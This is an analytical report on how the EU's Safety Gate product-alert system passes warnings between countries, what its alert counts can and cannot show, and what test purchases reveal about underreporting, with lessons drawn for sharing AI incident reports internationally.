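# Sharing AI incident reports between countries: lessons from Europe's Safety Gate product alerts

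## How a product alert crosses borders in Europe

Safety Gate, formerly called RAPEX, is the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. When a national authority acts against a dangerous toy, charger, perfume or car, it files an alert, and authorities elsewhere in Europe can then look for the same product in their own shops and on websites that sell to their residents. The 27 EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the system. Food, medicines and medical devices have separate alert systems. The European Commission counted 4,671 alerts in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and 5,794 follow-ups, which are reports from other countries of what they found or did after an alert (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026).

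An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. One well-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, which *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (Ruohonen, 2021) mentions among the safety problems of new technology. Where a law requires reporting above some threshold, an event that meets it is a "serious incident". AI raises the same problem as a dangerous charger, perhaps in a sharper form, because a company can offer one model in dozens of countries on the same day. A fault that hurts someone in Finland is then probably present in Portugal too, and the Portuguese authorities can act early only if the Finnish warning reaches them. Laws on reporting AI incidents are recent, but Safety Gate has more than twenty years of records on what happens to product warnings sent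 between countries.

### One alert from start to finish

In 2023 a Danish authority dealt with the "Falon Tech FTC137", a saw head for brush cutters, the motorised poles that gardeners use to clear undergrowth. The saw head had two unguarded lengths of chainsaw chain, which could break during use and injure someone. The EU had prohibited this type of attachment in 2012, yet the saw head was on sale through Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. The European Commission's *Safety Gate Alerts* (2024), a weekly list from March 2024, lists it under alert number A12/00472/24.

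A market surveillance authority is a national body that inspects products on sale and can ban, withdraw or recall them. The published alert does not record how the Danish authority found the saw head. According to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025), authorities generally find such products through national inspection and testing programmes or by investigating complaints.

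Once an authority has a suspect product, it assesses the risk. The saw head was handled under older rules, but the steps have barely changed. Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A "serious risk" is one that calls for rapid intervention, even if the harm would come slowly. The assessor writes a harm scenario, meaning a sequence of events that ends in an injury, and estimates its probability. Some hazards need no individual assessment because the evidence is already strong enough. For instance, a drawstring at the neck of a small child's garment always counts as a serious risk.

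Next, the authority orders a measure or the business takes one voluntarily, and both kinds belong in an alert. A ban stops sales, a withdrawal takes the product out of the supply chain, and a recall gets it back from people who have already bought it. Officials can also turn goods away at the border or have a marketplace delete an offer. In the case of the saw head, the distributor's listing was voluntarily removed from the marketplace on 15 September 2023. The alert doesn't include a recall, so people who had already bought the saw head may still be using it, although Denmark reported recalls of several nearly identical attachments in the same list.

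The Danish authority sends the file to Denmark's national contact point, the single office through which alerts enter and leave the country, instead of writing to Slovenia or Germany directly. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2639* (2024), the contact point checks that the file is complete and looks for an earlier alert on the same product. If another country has already filed one, the contact point adds a follow-up to that alert instead of opening a second one.

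The Commission then checks the file again. If it sends questions back, the few working days it has for the check start only when the answers arrive. It can also move the alert into a different category. It does not redo the risk assessment, and the country that filed the facts remains responsible for them. Once Commission staff validate the alert, it goes to every other country and a summary goes on the public website. The saw head had reached the public list by mid-March 2024, six months after the listing came down.

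In each receiving country, the contact point forwards the alert to the authorities concerned, including border control. They establish whether the product was sold in their country, decide what measure to take and run their own tests if necessary. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), the guidelines in force at the time, they were supposed to combine several search methods, including planned and random checks in shops, contact with the businesses named in the alert, enquiries to trade associations and automated searches of online marketplaces. Now, once an authority in one country has decided that a product is dangerous, authorities elsewhere must presume that it is. If two countries reach different conclusions from their own investigations, either can ask the Commission for an opinion, which both must take into account.

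Slovenia found the saw head on its market and took a measure, and its name appears at the bottom of the alert. Of the first sixteen Danish alerts on brush-cutter attachments in that list, this is the only one that names a second country. The other fifteen are hard to interpret. The list is a snapshot, and some reports may have come later. Countries also did not have to report a search that found nothing, so a blank could mean that the product was not on sale elsewhere, that somebody found it and did not report it, or that nobody looked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) changed this on paper by also requiring a follow-up when an authority has searched specifically for the product without finding it. An authority that finds the product and takes no measure must still explain why.

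### The public page and the restricted system

Every alert on the public website is an extract from a longer file. Only national authorities and the Commission have access to the Safety Gate Rapid Alert System, while anyone can visit the Safety Gate Portal. A full file can hold laboratory reports, the risk assessment, the number of items, the names and addresses of importers and retailers, and copies of invoices and customs declarations. The public summary has roughly what a shopper needs: pictures, a description, the risk, the measure taken and the other countries that acted. For the saw head, the details amount to a barcode, a model number, Allegro's offer number and a few sentences, and both the brand and the country of origin are listed as "unknown".

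Under the GPSR, information about measures against risky products should in general be public, within limits that protect investigations and professional secrets. A country that wants to keep part of an alert from the public must justify the request. Even if the Commission agrees, the other authorities receive the whole file and must protect it. This looks like one of the system's better features, because an authority can send thirty colleagues a test report and a list of importers without publishing either.

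BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, complains that outsiders cannot see how large the fines are or whether businesses carried out the measures listed in an alert.

### Which alerts are compulsory

Whether a country has to send an alert depends mainly on the level of risk. The current rules have these types:

| Type | What it reports | Who has to send it | What other countries must do |
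|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | A measure against a product that poses a serious risk | The country that took the measure | Report the measures and other actions they take |
| Other risk | A measure against a product with a lower risk | Nobody; the country must inform the Commission, but can use another channel | Nothing |
| For information | A measure that an authority is still considering, in an urgent case | Nobody | Nothing |
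| Commission alert | A product that probably poses a serious risk and on which no country has filed | Nobody; the Commission sends it after spotting such a product | Check, and file an alert if they take a measure |
| Follow-up | What a country found or did after another country's alert | Any country that acts on a serious-risk alert | Nothing |

The prefix of an alert's number shows its type. SR stands for serious risk. Finland used it in alert SR/02467/25, about a light-up toy hair braid on sale through Shein, with button batteries that a child could take out and swallow (European Commission, 2025, weekly list). OR stands for other risk. Iceland used it for a set of "Quantum Shield" stickers that broke the EU's rules on ionising radiation (European Commission, 2025, a different list). The saw head's prefix, A12, comes from Article 12 of the older directive, which already required alerts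 about serious risks.

The meaning of "for information" changed in December 2024, which affects comparisons of alerts across years. Until then, the category also included alerts with too little detail for anyone to act on. The old guidelines give the example of an alert without a product name, a brand or a picture. Countries had no duty to follow up "for information" alerts, but they sometimes did. In March 2024 Finland filed two of them about Baby Shark bath toys with a hard plastic fin that could cut a child. The manufacturer was recalling both toys and covered both recalls on one web page. Ireland reported that it had found the larger toy and taken a measure, but no other country appears on the alert for the smaller one.

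### Origins and the 2024 regulation

In July 1978 the media reported that four elderly people in the United Kingdom had caught botulism from one can of salmon. The British consumer association Which? asked its fellow BEUC members abroad whether their health authorities knew about the cases, and the authorities did not. BEUC immediately set up a warning system among its own members and began to campaign for an official one.

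A 1992 European directive required member states to tell the Commission about measures against dangerous products, as Ruohonen recounts, and a database of alerts existed in the 1990s. The General Product Safety Directive of 2001, or GPSD, turned this arrangement into RAPEX. The Commission's documents give different starting dates. According to its report on 2024, countries exchanged information informally from 2001 and compulsorily from 2002, while its 2026 announcement puts the launch in 2003, also the first year in its statistics, with 139 alerts. In November 2018 the Commission adopted guidelines under which RAPEX's public website would be called Safety Gate, and the GPSR later gave that name to the whole system.

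Enforcement stayed with the member states. Medicines and aviation have EU agencies, as Ruohonen points out, but in product safety the EU mostly coordinates and passes on information. Safety Gate's contents therefore depend on what thirty national administrations look for and decide to send.

The GPSR replaced the 2001 directive on 13 December 2024. Each country has to write a directive into its own law, which could produce thirty slightly different versions, whereas a regulation applies directly. The European Union cited these differences as a reason for the change, along with new technologies and the growth of online selling. Businesses must now report dangerous products and accidents through a Commission website, the Safety Business Gateway, and consumers have a separate reporting site. Online marketplaces have to register a contact point and take down dangerous offers when an authority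 orders it.

Under the regulation, the Commission may also give selected information to countries outside the system if the exchange is reciprocal and the partner protects confidential material. A non-EU country can join in full only if it aligns its product law with the EU's and accepts the same duties to notify and follow up. An AI incident network between, say, the EU, the United States and Japan would have no such common body of law.

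### Where a warning can get lost

A warning about an AI incident, like one about a saw head, can fail at four points before it protects anyone in a second country.

First, somebody with the power to act has to detect the danger. BEUC suspects that the alerts show only the "tip of the iceberg", and Europe has no common database of accidents and injuries from which anyone could work out how many dangerous products the alerts miss. Detection may be even harder for AI, because people harmed by a faulty system do not always know that AI played a part.

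An authority that knows about a danger may still not file an alert. The decision depends largely on its own risk assessment, which Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, BAuA, describes in *Safety Gate* as a "subjective process" even with a common guideline. The alert system also carries only reports of measures, so an accident produces no alert unless someone takes or plans a measure in response. An AI incident report describes an event, so a company or regulator can in principle send it before anyone has decided what to do. This could be an advantage for an AI network.

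Identification fails when the authority receiving an alert cannot tell which product it is about. In the Danish list, two alerts have different product names and Allegro offer numbers but the same barcode, so an inspector in another country who searched for only one of the names could easily miss the other offer. For an AI system, the equivalent identifiers are the model and its version, and many companies can build the same model into products whose names give no hint of it.

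The last point is follow-up, where the receiving country has to search for the product, act and report back. The GPSR requires countries to report the measures and other actions they take after a serious-risk alert. As worded, this duty does not require a report from an authority that takes no action.

Underreporting covers both the dangerous products that authorities never detect and those they detect but don't report to Safety Gate. It is the hardest loss to measure because these products do not appear in Safety Gate's records, whereas a vague alert, or one that other countries ignored, remains in the database for researchers to examine.

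## Which national authorities report, according to the alert counts

National authorities sent 2,117 alerts through Safety Gate in 2022, 3,412 in 2023, 4,137 in 2024 and 4,671 in 2025. From 2012 to 2022, the annual total had stayed between about 2,000 and 2,450, according to the European Commission's report on 2024.

The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) presents the rise in alerts as a sign that the system is becoming more effective. BEUC does not think the figures can show this. According to Iraola Iribarren's *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*, BEUC says more alerts could equally mean that products are less safe, or that controls are closer or more efficient.

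### Counts by country

In 2025 Italy sent 1,193 alerts, a quarter of the European total. Germany followed with 465 and France with 455. Iceland sent five, Romania two and Greece none.

Countries have long differed widely in how many alerts they send. Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021), in *Study to support the preparation of an evaluation*, a report for the Commission on the 2001 directive, counted 25,560 alerts on consumer products from 2005 to 2019. Germany sent 3,223, Hungary 2,667 and Spain 2,431. At the low end were Romania with 198, Belgium with 181, Croatia with 167 (counted only from 2013) and Luxembourg with 125.

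Dividing by population changes the order. Per million inhabitants, Hungary sent about 18 alerts a year over that period, Luxembourg 14, Croatia 6, Spain 3.5, Germany 2.6, Belgium 1.1 and Romania 0.7. Luxembourg moves from last in the raw count to second of the seven, and Germany drops from first to fifth. Belgium is near the bottom on both measures. Hungary, which has fewer inhabitants than Belgium, sent almost fifteen times as many alerts.

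The same sum for 2025, with the 2018 populations that Alleweldt and colleagues list, puts Hungary ahead of Italy:

| Country | Alerts in 2025 | Alerts per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 317 | 32 |
| Italy | 1,193 | 20 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 |
| France | 455 | 7 |
| Germany | 465 | 6 |
| Romania | 2 | 0.1 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 |

The Hungarian figure comes from the country's consumer protection authority, NATCP, which reports that Hungary ranked sixth in Europe by number of alerts. Iceland's place in the table means little, since one alert more or fewer would change its rate by about three per million.

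Population is an imperfect basis for comparing countries' alert counts. Each alert covers a product model, however many copies are on sale, and Luxembourg's 600,000 people can buy much the same phone chargers online as Germany's 83 million. If the counts depended on the number of dangerous models on sale, small countries would send nearly as many alerts as large ones. If they depended on the number of inspectors, alerts should grow roughly with population. The actual counts fit neither pattern well.

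### What a count can prove

Three quantities determine how many alerts a country sends:

*alerts = unsafe products on the market × share detected × share of those notified*

This equation is true by definition, and only its left-hand side, the count, is public. Many combinations on the right-hand side can produce the same count, so a high count can come from a dangerous market, diligent inspectors or officials who file readily.

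Suppose country A has 10,000 unsafe products on sale. Its inspectors find 2% of them, or 200, and it files alerts on half of those, or 100. Country B has only 500 unsafe products. Its inspectors find 25%, or 125, and it files alerts on 80% of those, also 100. The two countries have the same count in the annual report, although A's shoppers face twenty times as many unsafe products. If A doubles its detection rate to 4%, it files 200 alerts the next year. Readers could then conclude that A is twice as dangerous as B, or twice as vigilant, even though A's inspectors still miss 9,600 unsafe products.

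In questions and answers on the 2018 figures, reproduced in EUbusiness' *Safety Gate for dangerous products 2018* (2019), the Commission warns that a country's number of alerts "cannot be directly linked to the level of safety" on its market. It attributes differences between countries to factors including market size, import volumes, the inspection campaigns of a given period and the location of company headquarters.

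The rule against duplicate alerts also distorts the counts, because only the first country to file on a product gets credit for an alert. A country whose inspectors work mainly from other countries' warnings could therefore protect its residents well and still have a low count. A country's "share notified" depends partly on how often it files first, which is a separate matter from how many follow-ups it sends.

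An alert count shows that at least that many unsafe products existed. Greece's count of zero gives no useful minimum, and it is hard to believe that Greece had nothing to report. In 2018 Greek authorities inspected 850 products and found 100 of them dangerous, according to Alleweldt and colleagues, and those inspections covered only the types of product for which the EU has no specific safety law.

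Injury records don't help much in estimating the number of unsafe products. Alleweldt and colleagues estimated that about 11 million people a year go to hospital emergency departments in the EU with product-related injuries. The products most often involved, such as stairs, floors and sports equipment, bear little relation to those in the alerts, and many of the accidents come from haste, bad light or wet tiles rather than unsafe products. Tests on products bought from shops and websites are a better independent measure.

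The same applies to AI incidents. If an AI network published a table of reports by country, the country at the top might have the worst systems or merely the most attentive regulator, and readers could not tell which from the table alone.

### How much of the growth came from one fragrance

BMHCA (butylphenyl methylpropional, also known as Lilial) is a synthetic fragrance that manufacturers used widely in perfumes, lotions and household products. It can harm the reproductive system and irritate the skin, and the EU banned it in cosmetics from March 2022.

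In 2025, 36% of all alerts, about 1,680, concerned cosmetics. The European Commission reports that almost eight in ten of those involved the fragrance BMCHA, so about 1,300 alerts did. In *Product safety in the EU*, an article for the testing company Measurlabs, Pietiläinen counted more than 1,450 products with BMCHA in the exported alert data, or 87% of the cosmetics alerts.

The growth in alerts since 2022 can be split between cosmetics and other products using the cosmetics share in the Commission's yearly figures. The shares are rounded, so the last two columns are approximate.

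| Year | All alerts | Share for cosmetics | Cosmetics alerts | All other alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,117 | 10% | 210 | 1,900 |
| 2023 | 3,412 | 32% | 1,090 | 2,320 |
| 2024 | 4,137 | 36% | 1,490 | 2,650 |
| 2025 | 4,671 | 36% | 1,680 | 2,990 |

Roughly half of the growth in the yearly total between 2022 and 2025 comes from a single fragrance ingredient, BMCHA. The total grew by 2,554. BMCHA began to appear in the alerts only in late 2022, according to Pietiläinen, so its starting point was close to zero. It accounts for 51% of the growth on the Commission's figure of 1,300, and 57% on Pietiläinen's figure. The share would still be 43% even if every cosmetics alert in 2022 had concerned BMCHA, which is very unlikely.

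These alerts also took unusually little work to produce. Nearly all the products listed BMCHA on their packaging, so an inspector needed only to read the label. Measurlabs' chief executive remarks that "authorities did not need to test these products". The remark is credible because the company sells tests and has no obvious reason to play down the need for them.

The ban turned legal products into unsafe ones overnight, and the ingredient lists made them very easy to detect. Shoppers were probably less exposed to the fragrance in 2025 than in 2021, because nobody was taking these perfumes off the shelves before the ban.

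Italy's lead depends heavily on this campaign. Cosmetics made up 37% of Italian alerts in the European Commission's *Safety Gate 2022* (2023), 80% in *Safety Gate 2023* (2024), and 94% in *Safety Gate 2024* (2025). If the share stayed at 94% in 2025, Italy sent about 1,120 alerts on cosmetics and only about 70 on everything else, or 1.2 per million inhabitants, which is close to Belgium's old rate. Hungary's count depends less on the campaign. BMCHA accounted for 51% of its 2025 alerts, which leaves about 155 others, or 16 per million.

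Alerts on everything except cosmetics also rose, by more than half in three years. The number of BMCHA alerts had probably stopped growing by 2024, when it was already about 1,400, so the increase in 2025 came almost entirely from other products. Pietiläinen found 47% more serious-risk alerts on electrical appliances in 2025 than in 2024, and 21% more on toys. Alerts on appliances that could catch fire went from 25 to 125, and many alerts involved the online marketplaces Shein and Temu for the first time. She attributes this mainly to closer checks on goods that sellers ship directly to consumers from outside the EU. For these products the Commission's claim of growing effectiveness may well be right, although a rise in dangerous imports would also raise the counts.

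Alerts on clothing and textiles fell from about 630 a year in 2010 and 2012 to fewer than 200 in 2019. Alleweldt and colleagues think the earlier peak may have come from joint inspections of children's clothes and fancy dress, which ran from 2008 to 2014.

The mix of products in an individual country's alerts changes even faster. Fireworks made up 89% of Denmark's alerts in 2022. By 2024 the largest category was machinery, at 46%, probably because of the series on brush-cutter attachments that included the saw head. Clothing accounted for 91% of Romania's alerts in 2022, and cosmetics for 63% a year later. Changes this fast can come from an inspectorate's work plan, but not from changes in what is on sale in the country.

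Reports to an AI incident network might also cluster around problems that authorities can check easily. Anyone can quickly confirm that a chatbot gives out instructions it should refuse, but showing that a hiring system rejects qualified women slightly too often takes data and statistical work.

### Why some countries send so few alerts

A lack of inspectors is the obvious explanation. In data that Alleweldt and colleagues collected, the median country has 12.4 full-time staff per million inhabitants and carries out 407 inspections per million a year across all consumer products. The middle half of countries carry out between 102 and 1,152. These figures are all low, given that millions of products are on the market. Market surveillance authorities and other stakeholders both ranked shortages of staff and of money for product tests among the three biggest problems. The Cypriot service that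 handles toys, among other products, had about 5,000 euros for sampling and laboratory tests.

Belgium fits this explanation, with 62 inspections and 2.7 staff per million. Romania doesn't, because it reported 1,512 inspections and 26 staff per million, among the highest figures in Europe, yet sent fewer alerts per head than Belgium. Luxembourg had almost the same inspection rate as Romania, at 1,440, but sent about twenty times as many alerts per head as Romania did.

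The inspection data also leave out Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Hungary and Greece, so they cannot be used to check whether the countries that report the most inspect more. Countries count inspections differently too, and a glance at a label may count the same as a laboratory test.

For a few countries, the study also lists how many dangerous products the authorities found, mostly in 2018. These counts help show where in the identity alerts are lost. Romanian inspectors checked 15,245 products and found 41 dangerous ones, or 0.3%. Belgian inspectors checked 710 and found 283, or 40%. From 2005 to 2019, the two countries sent about the same number of alerts, averaging 13 and 12 a year. Romania seems to lose alerts at detection, because its inspectors find so few dangerous products. Belgium finds many but files alerts on perhaps one in 24.

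That ratio is crude. Inspectors deliberately choose suspicious products, countries differ in what they record as dangerous, and the Belgian figure covers only some sectors. Many of the 283 products may also have posed less than a serious risk, in which case Belgium had no duty to send an alert, or another country may have already reported them. Still, more inspectors would probably not raise Belgium's count much unless a larger share of what they find reaches the alert system.

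Dividing market surveillance among many authorities doesn't distinguish the countries that report many alerts from those that report few. Germany has about 70 such authorities, and one interviewee told Alleweldt and colleagues that each handles too few cases to develop a routine. Yet Germany had the highest total of alerts from 2005 to 2019. Hungary and Spain, which came next, also divide the work among several authorities and involve regional administrations. Belgium, by contrast, has one main authority, supported by a few specialised ones, and no regional bodies. Fragmentation may well waste money and produce conflicting decisions.

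National law can hold back an alert even after an authority has found a dangerous product. Poland sends an alert to Safety Gate only after a final decision, and the trader can first dispute the test results and then appeal. The Polish consumer protection office would like to file earlier, but it wants protection against claims from traders harmed by an early alert. Czech officials told the researchers that they had to be absolutely certain of a violation before they filed. One Czech authority, the CEI, sent an alert only if the product had also reached other member states. The old directive allowed this because it required alerts only when the risk could cross a border. In Germany, the state may be liable for an incorrect alert. Germany still files many alerts, so liability alone cannot determine how many a country files, though it may matter more for an authority with few lawyers.

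Trade and industry probably explain part of the German total. Motor vehicles accounted for half of Germany's alerts in 2024, and for all of Portugal's. According to the Commission's answers on 2018, many vehicle alerts begin with a manufacturer's own recall, so a country with large car makers accumulates alerts even when no inspector has found a fault. This effect would be much stronger for AI, because a few countries are home to most of the leading providers.

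None of these explanations accounts for sudden changes, because population, ports and the structure of government do not change in a year. Romania must have sent at least thirty alerts in 2024, since a smaller number could not produce its rounded shares of 53% for cosmetics, 16% for electrical appliances and 13% for toys. A year later it sent two. Spain averaged about 160 alerts a year from 2005 to 2019. In 2023 cosmetics made up three quarters of its alerts and "other" the remaining quarter, which suggests that it sent only a handful. A reorganisation, a vacant post or a new instruction at one office could cause such a drop, but the published figures do not show why either one happened.

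### Belgium in the food alert network

Food authorities in Europe have their own system, the Alert and Cooperation Network, which includes a rapid alert system for food and animal feed. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) counts 10,490 notifications in 2025, more than twice the number of Safety Gate alerts. Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium sent the most.

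Belgium's third place is surprising given its record on products, and it rules out the idea that Belgian officials are just bad at telling their neighbours about danger. Trade routes may partly explain it. Belgium and the Netherlands have Europe's two largest seaports, Antwerp and Rotterdam, and food notifications often start at the border. For mycotoxins (poisons from mould), border controls triggered 77% of the notifications on fruit and vegetables. But chargers and toys also arrive through Antwerp, so the port ought to raise Belgium's count of product alerts too.

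The rules on checks may account for more of the difference. For certain foods from certain countries, EU law sets how often border officials must check consignments, and the Commission reviews the list at least every six months. A Belgian official who opens a container of Turkish figs is following an EU rule, whereas product safety law lets each country decide how many toys to inspect, according to its own budget and priorities. In terms of the identity, only the food rules set a minimum for the share detected.

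The food network's notifications are a broader category than product alerts because they include requests for assistance, suspected fraud and cases about live animals. The Belgian product figures also end in 2019, six years before the food figures. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between Belgium's twelve product alerts a year and its place in the top three for food notifications.

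Even when countries must use a network, a few can send most of the reports. The food network added an animal welfare branch in October 2024, and using it became mandatory in February 2025. Agriland's *Over 10,000 food violation alerts sent to EU body in 2025* reports that Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands sent 77.5% of the branch's 929 notifications in 2025. Almost all concerned animals in transport, such as pigs in overheated lorries, so the three countries' large share must partly reflect where the lorries go.

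## What product tests and market sweeps show is missing from the alerts

Measuring underreporting requires finding dangerous products independently of the alerts, then checking how many of them have an alert. The European Commission's webcrawler found more than 20,800 dangerous products online in 2025, but it can't be used to measure underreporting because it searches only for products that already have an alert.

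Test purchases offer such a route. National authorities make some of them jointly, and consumer organisations make others. How testers choose their samples matters as much as the failure rate they report, because someone who buys only cheap, unbranded chargers will see more of them fail than someone who picks chargers at random.

### Joint tests by national authorities

Every year the Commission coordinates a campaign called Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products (CASP). Participating authorities choose a few product categories, buy samples in their own countries and have an accredited laboratory test each category to a common plan. They discuss the risks together, but each decides what to do about the products it bought.

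In 2019 the campaign tested 652 products in categories chosen by the member states, such as chargers, soft toys and slime. The European Commission's *Protecting European Consumers* (2020) found that 38% broke EU safety law and 11%, or 75 products, posed a serious risk. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, said the testing had added 75 products to the alert system. Because the rules bar duplicate alerts, these products had presumably been on sale without one until an authority happened to test them.

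The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* gives the results for each product category, from laboratory tests to alerts, with a cut-off date of 26 May 2025. Forty-one authorities from 25 countries took part in the 2024 campaign.

| Product | Tested | Failed | Serious risk | Recalls | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies' dummies and dummy holders | 145 | 66 | 32 | 21 | 20 |
| High chairs | 60 | 24 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
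| Lighting chains | 87 | 42 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Mini electric heaters | 80 | 43 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Disposable e-cigarettes | 57 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Children's and toy bicycles | 47 | 47 | 18 | 14 | 7 |
| Slime toys | 180 | 47 | 19 | 17 | 24 |

The serious-risk column adds up to 100, although the Commission's total is 102. Every category except slime had fewer alerts than products with a serious risk. Those differences add up to at least 37 products that an authority had judged to pose a serious risk but that had no new alert by the cut-off.

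Some of the 37 may already have had an alert from another country, and some alerts may have come later. Even so, the lack of alerts for the heaters is hard to explain. The authorities and the laboratory met to discuss the heaters in late November 2024, according to the European Commission's *CASP 2024 Mini electric heaters*. Six months later, the campaign had produced no alert for any of the seven that posed a serious risk.

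Whether an alert is compulsory depends on the risk assessment. A chemical above its legal limit automatically counts as a serious risk. That rule should have covered all 47 slime toys that failed, because 46 released too much boron and one too much lead, but the authorities recorded a serious or high risk for only 23. Across the whole campaign, 92 of the 287 products that failed have no risk level in the Commission's results, so it is impossible to tell whether alerts were compulsory for them.

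The slime test also repeated one from 2019, which had led to many alerts. The failure rate rose from 22% to 37% among sticky and liquid slimes and fell from 15% to 2% among dry and pliable ones. The Commission warns that the campaign's results are not a "statistically robust representation" of the European market, because authorities usually pick samples they suspect. The rise may therefore partly reflect authorities getting better at picking suspect slimes.

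Joint tests would suit AI systems well, since regulators in several countries could put the same questions to the same model in the same week. But the results would go out of date sooner. Alleweldt and colleagues point out that a product can be safe when it goes on sale and become risky after an update or the retraining of its machine-learning components.

### Recalls that stay within one country

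In the 2024 campaign, authorities reported 64 national recalls and 68 alerts, but the two did not match product by product. They reported fourteen recalls of bicycles but only seven alerts, and two recalls of heaters but no alerts. Including dummies, at least ten recalls had no matching new alert. Shoppers in one country may have learned that they should return a bicycle while inspectors in a neighbouring country received no alert about it from Safety Gate.

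The law permits some of these omissions. *Info & recommendations about toys*, from Austria's health and food safety agency AGES, still describes the old directive's exemption for risks that don't cross a border. A Europe-wide alert follows if a toy poses a serious risk and other member states may also be affected. For other dangerous toys, warnings appear in the national media. The exemption makes sense for a toymaker who sells at one Christmas market but is much harder to defend for a toy from an online marketplace. It would almost never suit an AI service that anyone with a browser can open.

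In its report on the heaters, the European Commission mentions no cross-border condition on the duty under the GPSR, but the duty still applies only to serious risks. In the 2024 campaign, 93 products were rated high, medium or low risk rather than serious, so the authorities could lawfully have kept all of them out of Safety Gate. They reported at least some anyway, since slime toys led to more alerts than there were slime toys with a serious risk.

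A missing alert can be a breach of the rules, a lawful choice or a delay. Anyone comparing recalls with alerts needs to know the risk level of each recalled product, but national recall notices may leave it out because they are often written for shoppers, who have little use for it.

### Test purchases by consumer groups

In 2020 six consumer organisations published tests of 250 products from marketplaces including Amazon, AliExpress, eBay and Wish. According to BEUC's *Two-thirds of 250 products bought from online marketplaces fail safety tests* (2020), they chose products "based on possible risks", and 66% failed. None of the seven carbon monoxide alarms detected a deadly amount of the gas, and none of the four smoke alarms detected smoke. Fourteen of 16 children's garments had dangerous cords. Nine of 29 plastic toys exceeded the legal limits for phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic.

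A newer round of tests used a fairer sampling method. In 2025 consumer groups from Belgium, Germany and Denmark bought 81 products on Temu and 81 on Shein, split equally between children's products, USB chargers and necklaces. Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025) describes the products as randomly chosen, so the results can represent those three categories on the two platforms, but not online shopping in general. Almost two thirds of the Temu products and 73% of the Shein products failed.

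Results varied widely by product category. Only one of the 27 chargers from Temu met all the requirements. Even allowing for the small sample, the true failure rate for such chargers is very likely above 80%. But all 27 necklaces from Temu passed. Five necklaces from Shein failed because of the chemicals in them, and one pendant was more than 85% cadmium, a toxic metal.

These tests cannot show exactly how many of the failed products lacked an alert, because the groups did not publish a check of each one against Safety Gate. Their follow-up does help explain how a known danger can stay out of the system. When Which? finds an unsafe product, it tells the marketplaces, which remove the listings each time, according to *66% of products tested from online marketplaces* (Stevens, 2020). In 2025 the Belgian group Testachats also wrote to the platforms. Shein took the reported items down within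 days and Temu after several weeks, but neither removed similar products. When Testachats reported defects as an ordinary shopper, it got standard replies and no action.

If a marketplace deletes an offer without involving an authority, other countries have no alert to act on. BEUC's *New data on unsafe products should lead to regulatory enforcement and update* (2025) notes that the GPSR gives consumer groups and authorities more scope to work together. An AI incident network would similarly miss faults that users or researchers report privately to a provider if the provider fixes them without informing a regulator.

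### What the market sweeps checked

In a product safety sweep, authorities in many countries check the same kinds of online offer at the same time. The GPSR introduced the method, and the first sweep, in 2025, covered childcare articles. It led to 252 orders to remove listings, 72 of them from Ireland, according to *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal of 252 baby product* (2025), an announcement by the CCPC, the Irish consumer authority. In its summary of the sweep, the European Commission calls the work "pro-forma checks".

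The second sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reported the results in September. Only 58% of the listings identified the product, gave the manufacturer's details and named a responsible person in the EU. Authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders. The share of marketplaces that had registered with the Safety Gate Portal and offered authorities a contact point rose from 53% to 91% in a year.

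The sweep checked listing information, not product safety, so a cot with an incomplete listing may be safe and a treadmill with a complete one may have a dangerous motor. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how many products are dangerous, and nobody can use it to estimate how many alerts are missing. It does suggest that inspectors will often struggle to identify a product or find its maker once they suspect a danger. A sweep of AI providers' published documents would be cheap to run in thirty countries at once, but it would have the same limits because it wouldn't test the systems themselves.

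### Do consumer groups exaggerate?

Purves and Echikson, in *Combating Unsafe Products*, a study with financial support from Amazon and Rakuten, say that the number of alerts had stayed near 2,000 a year for eight years while online shopping grew. They write that either the authorities had failed to keep up or "consumer groups are exaggerating the problem". They object that test purchases target a narrow range of risky goods, and cite a Commission survey in which 80.1% of consumers' concerns about unsafe products involved offline purchases and only 18.6% involved online ones. Amazon made a similar defence in 2020, when it called the failures "isolated incidents".

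Testing only risky products overstates the failure rate for the whole market. For example, if 40% of products are unsafe in the riskiest tenth of the market and 2% are unsafe in the rest, a group that tests only the riskiest tenth will report a failure rate of 40%, while the rate for the whole market is 5.8%. The 66% failure rate from 2020 came from targeted tests, so it is a poor guide to the average online purchase.

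Many failures are also less serious than the headlines suggest. Of the 162 Temu and Shein products, 110 fell short of EU standards but only about a quarter were potentially dangerous, according to the German broadcaster DW. (Belga News Agency's *70 per cent of Shein and Temu products violate safety standards* gives the number of failures as 112.) Most of the failed Temu chargers had faults of medium severity, such as plug pins that didn't survive a drop or twisting. The authorities' own tests show much the same pattern. Failed products outnumbered dangerous ones by roughly three to one in the authorities' 2019 and 2024 tests and in the consumer groups' 2025 round, although the groups' grades are not the same as the legal category of serious risk.

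Failure rates are often higher in official tests than in consumer groups' tests. In the UK, local authorities choose products by risk for a government testing programme, and between 76% and 86% of those products have failed each year since 2020, according to OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*. In the European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops*, a joint test from 2021, the failure rate was 88% for toys meant for children under three and 80% for other toys, and 53 samples posed a serious risk. Public authorities have less reason to seek publicity, so their results suggest that consumer groups are not exaggerating.

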